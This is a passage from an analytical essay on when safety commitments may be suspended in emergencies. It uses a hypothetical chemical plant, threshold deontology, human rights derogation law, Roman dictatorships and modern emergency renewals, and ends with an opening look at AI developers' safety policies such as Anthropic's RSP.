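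The owner can do better by agreeing in advance to a penalty for suspending the commitment, such as a deposit that she forfeits whether or not anything leaks. She could also let an outside inquiry decide afterwards whether she keeps her licence. A penalty gives her a reason not to declare false emergencies. It has to be larger than her profit from the suspension, or she will treat it as a fee. But if it is too large, it may stop her from acting in a real emergency.

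### How bad the consequences must be

Walzer's exemption resembles threshold deontology, which Larry Alexander describes and criticizes in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). On this view, it is wrong to kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would do more good than harm. But if it would save enough people, the act becomes permissible and perhaps a duty. Alexander adds that the case for overriding the prohibition is stronger when doing so averts something horrible than when it merely makes people very well off.

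The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which is lower for lesser wrongs. A sliding threshold suits safety commitments better, since adding a small risk to people's lives is a much lesser wrong than torturing them. The entry also describes absolutism, which Kant summed up in the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Absolutists avoid the problem of where to set a threshold, but they must let a million people die rather than torture one.

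#### Where the threshold lies

If the threshold is 1,000 lives, nobody has a good explanation of why it isn't 900 or 2,000. Alexander regards thresholds as arbitrary additions that rescue deontology from terrible counterexamples. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book on Alexander's work edited by Heidi Hurd, replies that whether they are arbitrary depends on how one understands a more basic issue in deontology. Raz's exclusionary reasons offer one way to understand it, since a pledge can exclude ordinary usefulness as a reason to break it without excluding the need to prevent a catastrophe. This limit would then be part of the pledge from the beginning, not added to rescue it.

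This doesn't supply a number, but an exact one often isn't needed. The six-month suspension causes 9.5 expected deaths. Suppose the medicine has a 25% chance of working. A lenient threshold of ten expected lives saved per expected death then requires 380 patients, and a strict threshold of 1,000 requires 38,000. The original 50 patients are too few under either threshold, and 50,000 are enough under both. People whose thresholds differ by a factor of 100 can therefore still agree about many cases. For the cases in between, the owner and her neighbours can choose a figure in advance, just as a legislature sets a voting age even though people mature gradually.

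#### One more life

Alexander also asks how a single life can change the verdict. With a threshold of 1,000, nobody may kill an innocent person to save 999 people. But someone could apparently drag one more person into danger and then kill the innocent person to save all 1,000. Threshold deontologists can refuse to count anyone who was put in danger for this purpose, much as Walzer refuses to count the deaths that Stimson's own government was planning. But this reply doesn't address cases where the thousandth person ends up in danger by accident.

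A better reply is that the threshold marks where two heavy considerations balance. At 999 lives, the reasons for killing are almost as strong as the reasons against, so a mistake in either direction is small compared with what is at stake. Critics answer that deontology then becomes consequentialism with an extra weight on one's own wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as such a theory. But theories that give the same verdicts can still differ on what is owed afterwards. A threshold deontologist can say that the victim still has a complaint, while a consequentialist who has weighed everything correctly owes nothing.

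It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold has been crossed. If only consequences count from then on, someone could justify killing 999 people to save 1,000. A ratio of 1,000 people saved for each person killed prevents this, because killing 999 people would then require saving 999,000.

#### Adding up harms

A threshold measured in lives assumes that harms to different people add up to something worse. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in 1977, arguing that no single person suffers the combined harm. If he was right, a million deaths are no worse than one, and no number of victims could reach the threshold. Few deontologists accept this, since it implies there is no reason to save five people instead of one.

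Adding up harms without limit leads to a different problem. In *Comparing harms*, Norcross (1997) considers a vast number of people whose mild headaches will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. If every headache counts for a little, enough of them will outweigh a life. Norcross accepts this conclusion and argues that people already act on it when they refuse to lower speed limits, accepting some deaths to save many people a little time. His critics often prefer to add up only harms serious enough to compare with a death, such as other deaths or permanent paralysis.

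The critics' rule seems right for emergencies. A product that saves a billion people ten minutes each may be worth a great deal, but the loss of those minutes is not an emergency that entitles a company to drop its safety pledge. A government may reasonably accept some road deaths for similar benefits, but it makes such rules in advance, for everyone, and drivers also benefit.

### What the law of emergencies requires

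Walzer imagines himself in the "seat of power", deciding alone whether the emergency is real. Human rights law addresses much the same problem but adds procedures and outside judges. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) allow a state to derogate, which means to lawfully suspend some of its obligations for a time. Both require a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", and both allow only what the situation strictly requires. A government therefore can't justify a measure just by showing that it would do more good than harm.

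The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially. The government may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must tell the other states which obligations it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. The European Convention has a similar duty of notification, and its general ban on discrimination still applies unless a state derogates from that too.

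Governments may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery or the rule against punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. They may not suspend the right to life either, though the European Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also protects freedom of thought and religion in all circumstances, and its article on torture forbids medical experiments on people who have not freely consented. Even in an emergency, therefore, a government could not approve the owner's secret release of medicine over the town.

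In 1984 a group of legal experts spelled out these conditions in the Siracusa Principles, which are influential but not binding. They require a threat that affects the whole population and at least part of the country, and that endangers people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify. The danger must be actual or imminent, not merely feared, and a government may not suspend a right if ordinary measures would work. Afterwards it should restore all rights in full, review the lasting effects and compensate people who suffered injustice, which gives it practical ways to settle the debt Walzer describes.

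In General Comment 29 (2001), the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 4 as requiring that derogating measures be exceptional and temporary, and that their main purpose be a return to normal. Even after a major industrial accident, a government has to justify each measure as well as the emergency. The Committee also rules out hostage-taking, which Article 4 doesn't mention and which Trotsky's government practiced in 1919.

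#### A and Others

British courts tested these rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parliament gave the Home Secretary power to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. To allow this, the government derogated from the right to liberty. Several detainees challenged the power, and in December 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the government eight to one.

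Only one of the nine, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. He thought that terrorists could kill many people without endangering the country's existence as a free society. The other judges in the majority accepted the government's assessment of the danger but not its response. The law did not apply to British citizens, although some of them posed the same kind of threat. Foreign suspects were also free to go to any country that would take them, as one had done by going to France, and could continue their plans from there. It was therefore hard to believe that detention was strictly necessary.

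The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The detainees had argued that the derogation was invalid because the emergency had no foreseeable end. The court replied that its case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. It added that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before acting. It accepted that the length of an emergency may affect whether the response is proportionate, and noted that Parliament reviewed the British measures every year. The court awarded the detainees whose rights had been violated less than €4,000 each, partly because the government had been trying to deal with a real emergency.

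The ruling sensibly sets no maximum length, since a war doesn't end because a deadline has passed. But this removes a limit that people tend to assume an emergency has. If an emergency can last for decades, the requirement of strict necessity has to limit the exemption instead, and someone has to keep checking that it is met.

The judges mostly deferred to the government's assessment of the danger, which relied on secret intelligence, but they could see for themselves who had to bear the burden. Similarly, outsiders may not be able to check the plant owner's estimate of a release, but they will notice if she moves her own family out of town.

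### Conditions for an emergency exemption

Walzer and the lawyers agree on enough to make a single list. An emergency exemption from a safety commitment is justified only if it meets these conditions:

1. A disaster threatens people's lives or something comparably important.
2. It will probably happen before anyone can restore the protection.
3. The danger is new or unusually severe, rather than a standing condition that people knew about when they made the commitment.
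4. The suspension is likely to avert the disaster, and nothing milder would.
5. The good it does greatly exceeds the harm it risks.
6. It covers no more activities, places or days than the danger requires.
7. It does not single out some people to bear the risk without a good reason.
8. Some protections, such as alarms and the right to leave, stay in force throughout.
9. The person who wants it announces it with reasons, and someone with nothing to gain can refuse or end it.
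10. The commitment returns in full when the danger has passed, and those who bore the risk receive compensation.

The table applies the conditions that depend most on the facts to three cases. In the two medical cases, the medicine has a 25% chance of saving all the patients.

| | Overheating tank | New epidemic, 50,000 patients | Long-known disease, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen before the shell is repaired? | Yes, within a week | Yes, if the epidemic is spreading fast | Only for patients who will die before then |
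| Is the danger new? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could something milder avert it? | Perhaps, if the tank can be drained | Perhaps, if another plant can make the medicine | Perhaps, if another plant can make the medicine |
| Expected lives saved per expected death | About 1,900 | About 1,300 | About 1.3 |
| When would it end? | After two days | When the epidemic does | Never, if people keep falling ill |

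The tank case easily qualifies for an exemption if nobody can drain the tank. The epidemic case probably does too, if no other plant can make the medicine and an outside authority agrees. The original request fails several conditions, and the owner can't fix it just by being more open about it.

The third condition is more complicated if the owner is at fault. The Vienna Convention doesn't let a state escape a treaty because of a change it caused by breaking its own obligations. But if the tank overheated because the owner neglected it, her neighbours will still want her to run the plant for two days. It would be absurd to let them die to punish her. She should instead lose control of the decision and owe more afterwards.

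The comparison with human rights law has limits. A government has a duty to protect everyone in the country, and voters can remove it. A company has no such duty and can't be voted out, so where there is time it should ask a public authority for an exemption instead of declaring one itself. Governments aren't free to grant every exemption, either. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which followed a methane explosion that killed 39 people living beside a rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous industrial activities. States may not suspend that right even in an emergency, though they have some freedom to decide which precautions are reasonable.

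### Calling a delayed benefit an emergency

People who want to suspend a commitment for the sake of a future good can try to meet these conditions by describing the good as a harm averted. If a medicine would save lives, they can count everyone who dies waiting for it as a victim of the delay. On Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about five million people would die during a month's delay in curing all causes of death. Nearly everyone would call an earthquake that killed that many people an emergency.

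These deaths are grave and imminent, but people already knew about disease and ageing when they made their commitments. If ordinary mortality were enough to suspend a pledge, the pledge would never have been in force, because people die from these causes every day. There would also be no normal state to return to, so the exemption would last until medicine had abolished death. Walzer's judgement about the later bombing raids supports this conclusion, since he denied that reaching a good result sooner could justify what only the prospect of catastrophe had justified before.

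A dying patient's illness is plainly an emergency for her and her doctor, even if other people died of the same disease last year. Her emergency gives the owner an urgent reason to repair the shell, look for another manufacturer and pay neighbours who agree to move. It does not by itself justify endangering neighbours who have not agreed.

She has a better argument if the disease is old but the cure is new. When she made the pledge, nobody could save these patients, and now perhaps she can. That is a good reason to reopen the pledge with the people it protects. If there are 50,000 patients, the benefit may even be large enough to pass a threshold even though no new danger has arisen. But she should ask for a revision instead of claiming an emergency exemption, unless many people would die in the time it takes to consult her neighbours.

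#### Choosing a baseline

Like Jonas's distinction between a terrible and a wonderful future, the distinction between averting harm and securing a benefit depends on the baseline with which people compare the result. People respond very differently to the two descriptions. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the students told that the safer programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. Among those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Someone who wants others to accept a gamble therefore has a reason to talk about the deaths that will occur without it.

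A sensible baseline for emergency exemptions is what people could reasonably expect when the commitment was made. An epidemic makes them worse off than that, whereas a cure for an old disease makes them better off. A drawback is that the baseline includes whatever misery existed at the time. A region that has always had malaria doesn't count as having an emergency, while a rich city where malaria appears for the first time does. The baseline is therefore fair only if it is used only to decide who may set a commitment aside without asking. It shouldn't be used to decide how much help people deserve, since people in the region with malaria may deserve more.

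#### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The owner's neighbours can also point out that she would cause their deaths if the plant leaked, whereas if she keeps it idle she only fails to save her patients. Most people think that causing a death is worse. Critics say that failing to prevent a death is just as bad when one could easily do so. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, objects that if the difference is so important in itself, it should presumably matter to the people who die. A patient who dies because the plant stood idle has lost as much as a neighbour who dies from a leak.

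A reader of the essay suggested a practical reason for the distinction. People can easily create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing others, and a rule against causing harm protects everyone from them. The reader added that when one person does nothing, someone else may still step in. Both arguments apply to the plant, because the owner could exaggerate the shortage of medicine, and another manufacturer might supply it if she doesn't. Both arguments are weaker when the shortage is beyond doubt and no other manufacturer exists.

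The pledge also gives the neighbours a claim that doesn't depend on the distinction, because the owner promised them safety but made no promise to her patients. The answer would be less clear if she had also contracted to supply a hospital whose doctors then stopped ordering from anyone else. Her patients would then have relied on her too, and she would break a commitment to them by keeping the plant idle.

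## Whether a promise to stop later holds anyone back

The sixth premise of the future-benefit argument is that the suspension will end and the commitment will return. Even if the owner of the plant sincerely means to stop when the six months are over, she will have to decide again on that day, and she may have as good a reason to continue as she had to begin.

### Renewing for the same reason

Suppose the owner thinks the medicine has a 50% chance of working in the first six months. That means 25 expected lives saved against 9.5 expected deaths, so the suspension passes the expected-value test if we leave out trust. The first batch fails. Her chemists find the fault and say the next batch has a 50% chance of working. Fifty patients still need it, nobody has repaired the shell, and another six months would add the same risk as before. The comparison is again 25 against 9.5, and it will be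 the same after every failure as long as the chemists keep estimating a 50% chance.

| Six-month periods | Chance of a release, judged from the start | Added expected deaths in total | Chance of failing every time if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 19 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 28 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 47 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 91 | 0.1% |

After three periods, the total expected deaths among the neighbours exceed the 25 lives that one attempt could be expected to save. This doesn't prove that any one renewal was a mistake. Stopping can't undo a risk people have already run, so the owner is right to compare only the next period's risk with the next period's benefit. If every attempt really had a 50% chance of success, it would even be a good plan to try up to three times and stop at the first success. On average, the plan would save about 44 lives and cause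 about 17 deaths, because half the time it would end after one attempt.

Her mistake is to keep the same estimate after each failure. A medicine with a 50% chance on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about once in a thousand. A more sensible owner might start 80% sure that her method can work at all, and think that, if so, each attempt has a 62.5% chance of success. The first attempt would still have a 50% chance. But each failure would make her less sure that the method can work, so the second attempt would have a 37.5% chance, the third 22.5% and the fourth about 11%. That is below the plant's break-even point of 19%, so she would stop after three failures.

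The owner who never stops may be honest. There is always a particular fault to blame for the last failure, and her chemists really have fixed it. She also decides for herself whether a failure was a setback or a sign that the method doesn't work, and she stays in business while she decides.

### Plans that stop looking best

Elster listed time-inconsistency among the things people bind themselves against. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that it can keep even a government with good information, fixed aims and no weakness of will from getting the best result. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, the government makes the best choice available, given what people have already done and that it will choose the same way later. They show that such a policy usually produces worse results than a rule would.

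In one of their examples, a country would be better off with no houses on a certain flood plain, but if people did build there, it would be best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build any, and people would stay away if they believed this. But they know the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

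Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment $u$ falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only if prices rise faster than people expected:

$$u = u^* + \lambda\,(x^e - x)$$

Here $x$ is inflation, $x^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $\lambda$ is a positive number. A government that chooses inflation afresh each year will be tempted to create a little more than people expect. But people can see the temptation, so they expect the extra inflation. On average $x^e$ then equals $x$, and unemployment stays where it was. A government that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

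Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when the policymaker takes the whole future into account. By the time she chooses, people have already acted on what they expected her to do. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a despot or a conflict of interests.

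The owner's renewals are a simpler problem than this one because they would go wrong whatever anyone expected. But the town also has a problem much like the flood plain. If everyone expects the owner to renew, hospitals will put patients on the medicine and stop looking for alternatives, other manufacturers will not spend money on a competing plant, and the owner will have little reason to hurry the repair. When the six months end, more patients will depend on her than before and nobody else will be able to supply them, so she can truthfully say that stopping now would be terrible. If everyone had been certain that the plant would stop, they would have prepared, and stopping would do much less harm.

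### The Roman dictatorship

The best-known temporary power with a strict limit is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic, which Ackerman (2004) describes in *The Emergency Constitution*. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two heads of government who served for a year, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he lost power by agreeing that there was an emergency. This gave him a strong reason to resist unless he thought the emergency was real.

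A dictator had wide military and police powers, including the power of life and death. But the Senate controlled his money, he could not judge civil cases, and he could not start an offensive war. He had to leave after six months, and nobody could renew his term. According to Ackerman, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them broke this rule or used his powers to name another dictator at the end. (The historian Livy mentions one who stayed longer, Camillus, whom the Romans supposedly kept in office for a year after the Gauls had sacked the city.)

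The Romans stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC. In 82 BC the general Sulla captured Rome with his own army, and a new law made him dictator, with no end date, so that he could write laws and put the state in order. He had hundreds of opponents killed, perhaps thousands, and rewrote the constitution. Then he resigned, which surprised most people. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC and later for about a year. He was then appointed for ten years, and early in 44 BC he took the office for life. A group of senators murdered him within weeks, and the Romans abolished the dictatorship.

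Both men got past the six-month limit legally, through new laws that gave them longer terms. The old limit had held because earlier dictators depended on other people. The Senate paid for their wars, their soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home, and they would soon be living among men of equal rank who could take revenge for any abuse. Sulla's soldiers expected their rewards from him, so nobody in Rome could refuse him a longer term.

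Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like the ropes that held Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as their rivals and later majorities. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who thought that in politics people never try to bind themselves. Constitution-makers also tend to work in turbulent times, when they may be in the grip of the passions they should guard against. A nation usually has no outside party that can hold it to its commitments in the way that Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast.

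This counts against a limit that the owner sets for herself, but not against one that others impose on her, and the plant's neighbours don't care who sets the limit. If she writes a six-month limit into her company's rules, she can change the rules in month five, but she would need the town's permission to change the same limit in her operating licence.

### Powers that outlived their dates

Modern governments have used many temporary powers that researchers can study. A commentary from Temple University describes an "exit problem" in the law of emergencies. Constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and how, but do much less to settle how it ends. A common remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it.

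#### The United States

The United States adopted this remedy after a Senate committee, formed in 1973, discovered four forgotten emergencies still in force. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that a new emergency under the Act lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it.

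The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations. At least 47 were still in force in late June 2026, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the president renewed the emergency as recently as November 2025. The number of emergencies in force has grown since February 2021, when the Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38.

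Two entries in the Brennan Center's list show how routine the renewals have become. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an order protecting Iraq's development fund but left the emergency in place, and it was still in force twelve years later. In 2018 the president renewed an emergency about Iranian oil two months late, after it had technically lapsed.

The main reason is that the person who uses the powers also decides whether to keep them. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes that no law defines an emergency, so in practice the president does. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains how Congress lost its check. The original Act let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress now needs a two-thirds majority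 in each house to override a president's veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Courts often decline to review declarations. In January 2026 Trump extended an energy emergency for another year without a new explanation.

Most of these emergencies were declared to impose sanctions on foreigners, under a law that lets the president control economic transactions once he has declared an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024) says that emergencies under this law often last nearly a decade. It may be sensible to keep sanctions on North Korea for that long. The list shows that a yearly expiry date does very little when the person who wants the measure can renew it with a notice, but it doesn't show that Americans live under rule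 by decree.

#### Egypt and the Patriot Act

In Egypt, a renewable state of emergency had far worse effects. The government declared it after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in October 1981, and it allowed police to hold people without charge and special courts to try civilians. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, promised in his 2005 election campaign to replace it with an anti-terrorism law, then extended it in 2006, 2008 and 2010. It expired on 31 May 2012, more than a year after mass protests drove him from office.

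Egypt's 2014 constitution set a much stricter limit on states of emergency. An emergency could last three months, and the government could extend it once, for three more, if two-thirds of parliament agreed. The next nationwide emergency began in April 2017 and lasted, apart from short gaps, until October 2021. Whenever it reached the limit, the government let it expire and declared a new one, sometimes within days.

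The American Patriot Act had a more mixed history. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance powers an end date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept end dates for the other two, one allowing wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and the other allowing the seizure of business records. Congress extended these two nine times. They lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on the terms of another extension.

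By then the sunset clause had done some good. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the power over business records to collect data on Americans' phone calls in bulk. An official oversight board found no threat to the country against which the programme had made a concrete difference. Because the power was due to expire in 2015, Congress had to act to keep it, and when it renewed the power it ended the bulk collection. The earlier deadlines had achieved much less because few members of the public knew what the agency was doing.

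### Emergencies that ended

The Brennan Center's list also includes many emergencies that did end. George W. Bush suspended a wage law for eight weeks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Nobody renewed the 2009 emergency over H1N1 flu. The sanctions emergency against South Africa began in 1985 and ended in 1991, as the country was dismantling apartheid.

Covid-19 provides the largest set of cases, because many governments declared emergencies within a few weeks of one another. New Zealand's emergency lapsed every seven days unless the government renewed it, and ended after seven weeks. Finland's lasted three months. The Spanish parliament extended its first state of alarm six times and let it end in June 2020. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after they began, as Parliament had planned. Congress ended the American emergency in April 2023,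 and by then most other countries' emergencies had also ended.

Some people had expected worse. Early in the pandemic, V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, warned in *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline during the crisis. The paper opened with Hungary, whose parliament had just let Viktor Orbán, the prime minister, rule by decree indefinitely. His government gave up those powers in June 2020, but it declared another emergency that November and another in 2022, over the war in Ukraine.

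Most pandemic emergencies may have ended, when so many others didn't, because the restrictions fell on nearly everyone, including the voters and businesses that governments relied on. They also cost the state a great deal of money, and anyone could look up the number of people in hospital. American sanctions mostly burden foreigners, and Egypt's emergency mostly burdened the government's opponents, so the people who renewed them had little reason to end them. This is only a plausible reading of a few cases, but it fits the plant well, since an owner who lives two streets from the vessels will be keener to see the shell repaired than one who lives abroad.

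Some emergency powers can also remain after the emergency ends. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. Two days before it ended in 2017, President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that let the authorities keep milder versions of several emergency powers. For example, they could still restrict a suspect's movements without a criminal charge. Anyone who checked only whether the declared emergency ended would count France as a success despite the powers that remained.

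### Emergencies and the decline of democracy

Long emergencies may do harm by damaging democratic institutions. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, the chance during an emergency would be 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

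It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause decline, because countries in trouble declare more of them. In a hypothetical group of 100 democracies where emergencies have no effect, 20 are in serious trouble and have a 12% chance of decline, while the other 80 have a 4% chance. Half of the troubled countries and a tenth of the stable ones declare an emergency. The countries that declared one would then decline about 70% more often than the rest, almost the same difference as in the real data.

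In an earlier edition of the same work, *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) acknowledged this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. They estimated the increase at 59%, also for sixty democracies over the same years, so the figure evidently depends on choices in the analysis. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar wealth and similar amounts of unrest, but they can't measure everything that makes a government nervous.

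The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied the question through constitutions, which countries have usually written before a crisis begins. In *Emergencies* (2022), they reported that nine out of ten constitutions provide for emergencies. They then compared natural disasters of similar severity and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The higher death tolls surprised them, since extra powers are supposed to save lives. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

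The study's method avoids some of the problems with comparing calm countries and troubled ones, but not all of them, because a country that gives its rulers sweeping powers may also have worse building inspectors. The result still weakens the usual argument for lifting limits on the person in charge, which is that people will die otherwise.

Governments can also use emergency powers without formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five countries that had been stable democracies and then declined. Their governments declared emergencies, but they also used powers that worked the same way under other names, and they described the measures they wanted as urgent and necessary. A company owner can likewise suspend a safety commitment without announcing it, by telling her staff each Monday that this week is exceptional. Statistics on declared suspensions would not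 include her case.

### Exceptions that become the rule

Some philosophers have drawn a darker conclusion from cases like Egypt's. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought that no law could settle beforehand what counts as an emergency, and that power therefore really belongs to whoever decides. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). A year earlier, in *Dictatorship*, he had distinguished a commissarial dictator, who suspends a constitution to save it, from a sovereign dictator, who suspends it to create a new one. Rome's early dictators were commissarial, and Sulla came close to being sovereign.

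On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties "until further notice". The decree stayed in force for twelve years, until Germany's defeat. Walter Benjamin, a Jewish critic who had fled to France, wrote in 1940 that the oppressed know from their own history that the state of emergency is the rule. He meant that emergencies last too long, and also that people without power have seldom had the protections an emergency suspends.

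The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben turned these remarks into a general theory in *State of Exception* (2003). He argued that governing by exception had become normal even in democracies, citing the United States' indefinite detention of terrorism suspects. In February 2020 he suggested that governments had exhausted terrorism as a pretext for exceptional measures and had found an ideal new one in an epidemic.

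The American renewals and Egypt's thirty years support the theory, but the pandemic mostly counts against it. Governments took some of the most sweeping peacetime powers that democracies had seen, and most gave them up within about three years. Agamben's defenders can answer that the powers survive in ordinary law, and some did in France. But if the theory is confirmed whether an emergency continues or ends, no evidence could count against it.

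Schmitt's claim fits the American president better than it fits South Korea's. A South Korean president can decide on the exception, but the constitution obliges him to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening of 3 December 2024. Assembly members climbed fences to get past the troops, and within about three hours all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end it. Yoon gave way before dawn, about six hours after his declaration, and later lost his office.

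It also mattered that the soldiers did not clear the chamber. Schmitt would say that the soldiers really decided, and no rule is safe if the people with the weapons are determined to break it. But they usually aren't, and then it matters a great deal whether a legislature needs half its votes or two-thirds to end an emergency.

### Terms that can hold

Ackerman wants emergencies to become harder to renew the longer they last. Under his proposal, a government could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for two more months would take 60% of the votes, another two months 70%, and every later renewal 80%. On a town council of 20 members, the owner would need 11 votes at first, then 12, 14 and 16.

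The rising majorities give smaller and smaller minorities the power to end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to restrain governments from the start, because a president who will soon need his opponents' votes has a reason to use his powers gently. It also gives nervous legislators political protection, since they can vote for the emergency twice before opposing another extension. In Israel, which has no such scale, parliament can renew an emergency every year by a simple majority, and Ackerman notes that the country has been in one since its creation.

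The scheme has weaknesses. The Hungarian parliament gave Orbán his powers in 2020 by 137 votes to 53, or 72%, which would have passed every step except the last. A government could also do as Egypt's did and declare a new emergency whenever the old one became too hard to renew, so the rule has to cover any later emergency over the same danger. The scale can also end an emergency while the danger remains. If an epidemic lasted two years, five members of the council could stop the medicine while people were still dying. Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional terrorist attacks and admits that no legal structure would cope with constant ones.

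A fixed end date is worth having even without rising majorities, because people must then make a decision and, as in 2015, can use what they have learned. By itself it does little else. If the owner can extend the date, her neighbours should treat it only as a forecast of when the suspension will end.

A stated test for success can restrain the owner more, if someone else judges the result. "Until the medicine works" has no end if the medicine never works, so the test also needs a condition for failure. The terms might allow three batches, count a batch as a success if 30 of its 50 patients recover, and have the hospital do the counting. The limit would stop even an owner who never lost hope, though a sensible one would have stopped after three failures anyway.

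Reports matter only if somebody will act on them. The National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for more than forty years they ignored this requirement. The owner could likewise send the council a long report every month without much effect. The reports would have more effect if the plant had to stop whenever the council failed to vote on one.

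A duty to restore or compensate works best if it costs more as time passes. Ackerman proposes paying innocent people for every day they spend in emergency detention. If the owner paid each household a weekly sum that rose every month, she would have a growing reason to finish the repair. She could also deposit the full price of the new shell with the town before the plant starts, so that the town could complete the work if she didn't. Then she couldn't claim in month seven that she needs another six months of sales to pay for the shell.

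The most important question is still who decides. In Rome, in South Korea and in most parliaments during the pandemic, people who did not hold the emergency powers had a real say in how long those powers lasted. In Egypt and the United States, the person using them effectively decided. So the owner's neighbours can't rely much on her sincerity, her description of the suspension as temporary, or any date or test she controls. They can rely more on a licence that expires unless the town renews it, on payments that rise, and on preparations that make stopping easier.

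Even good terms can't guarantee that the commitment will return. The town may come to want the medicine as much as the owner does and vote to run the plant without a shell permanently, much as Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent. If the people at risk agree, they have accepted a revision, and the owner has broken no promise about the date. But a majority may agree mainly because it lives upwind and so faces less of the risk. A neighbour who wants to know in the first week whether the suspension will end after six months can learn most by finding out whether the owner has ordered the new shell.

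## Exemptions and revisions in AI developers' safety policies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made safety pledges to the public, much as the plant's owner did to the town. They write the exceptions themselves, decide whether those exceptions apply, and can replace the whole policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones.

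Most of the policies rest on if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a particular dangerous thing. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The company would then need stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

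*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, attributes the first policy's force to Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was easy to keep until holding back meant giving up a lot.

### Clauses that release a developer

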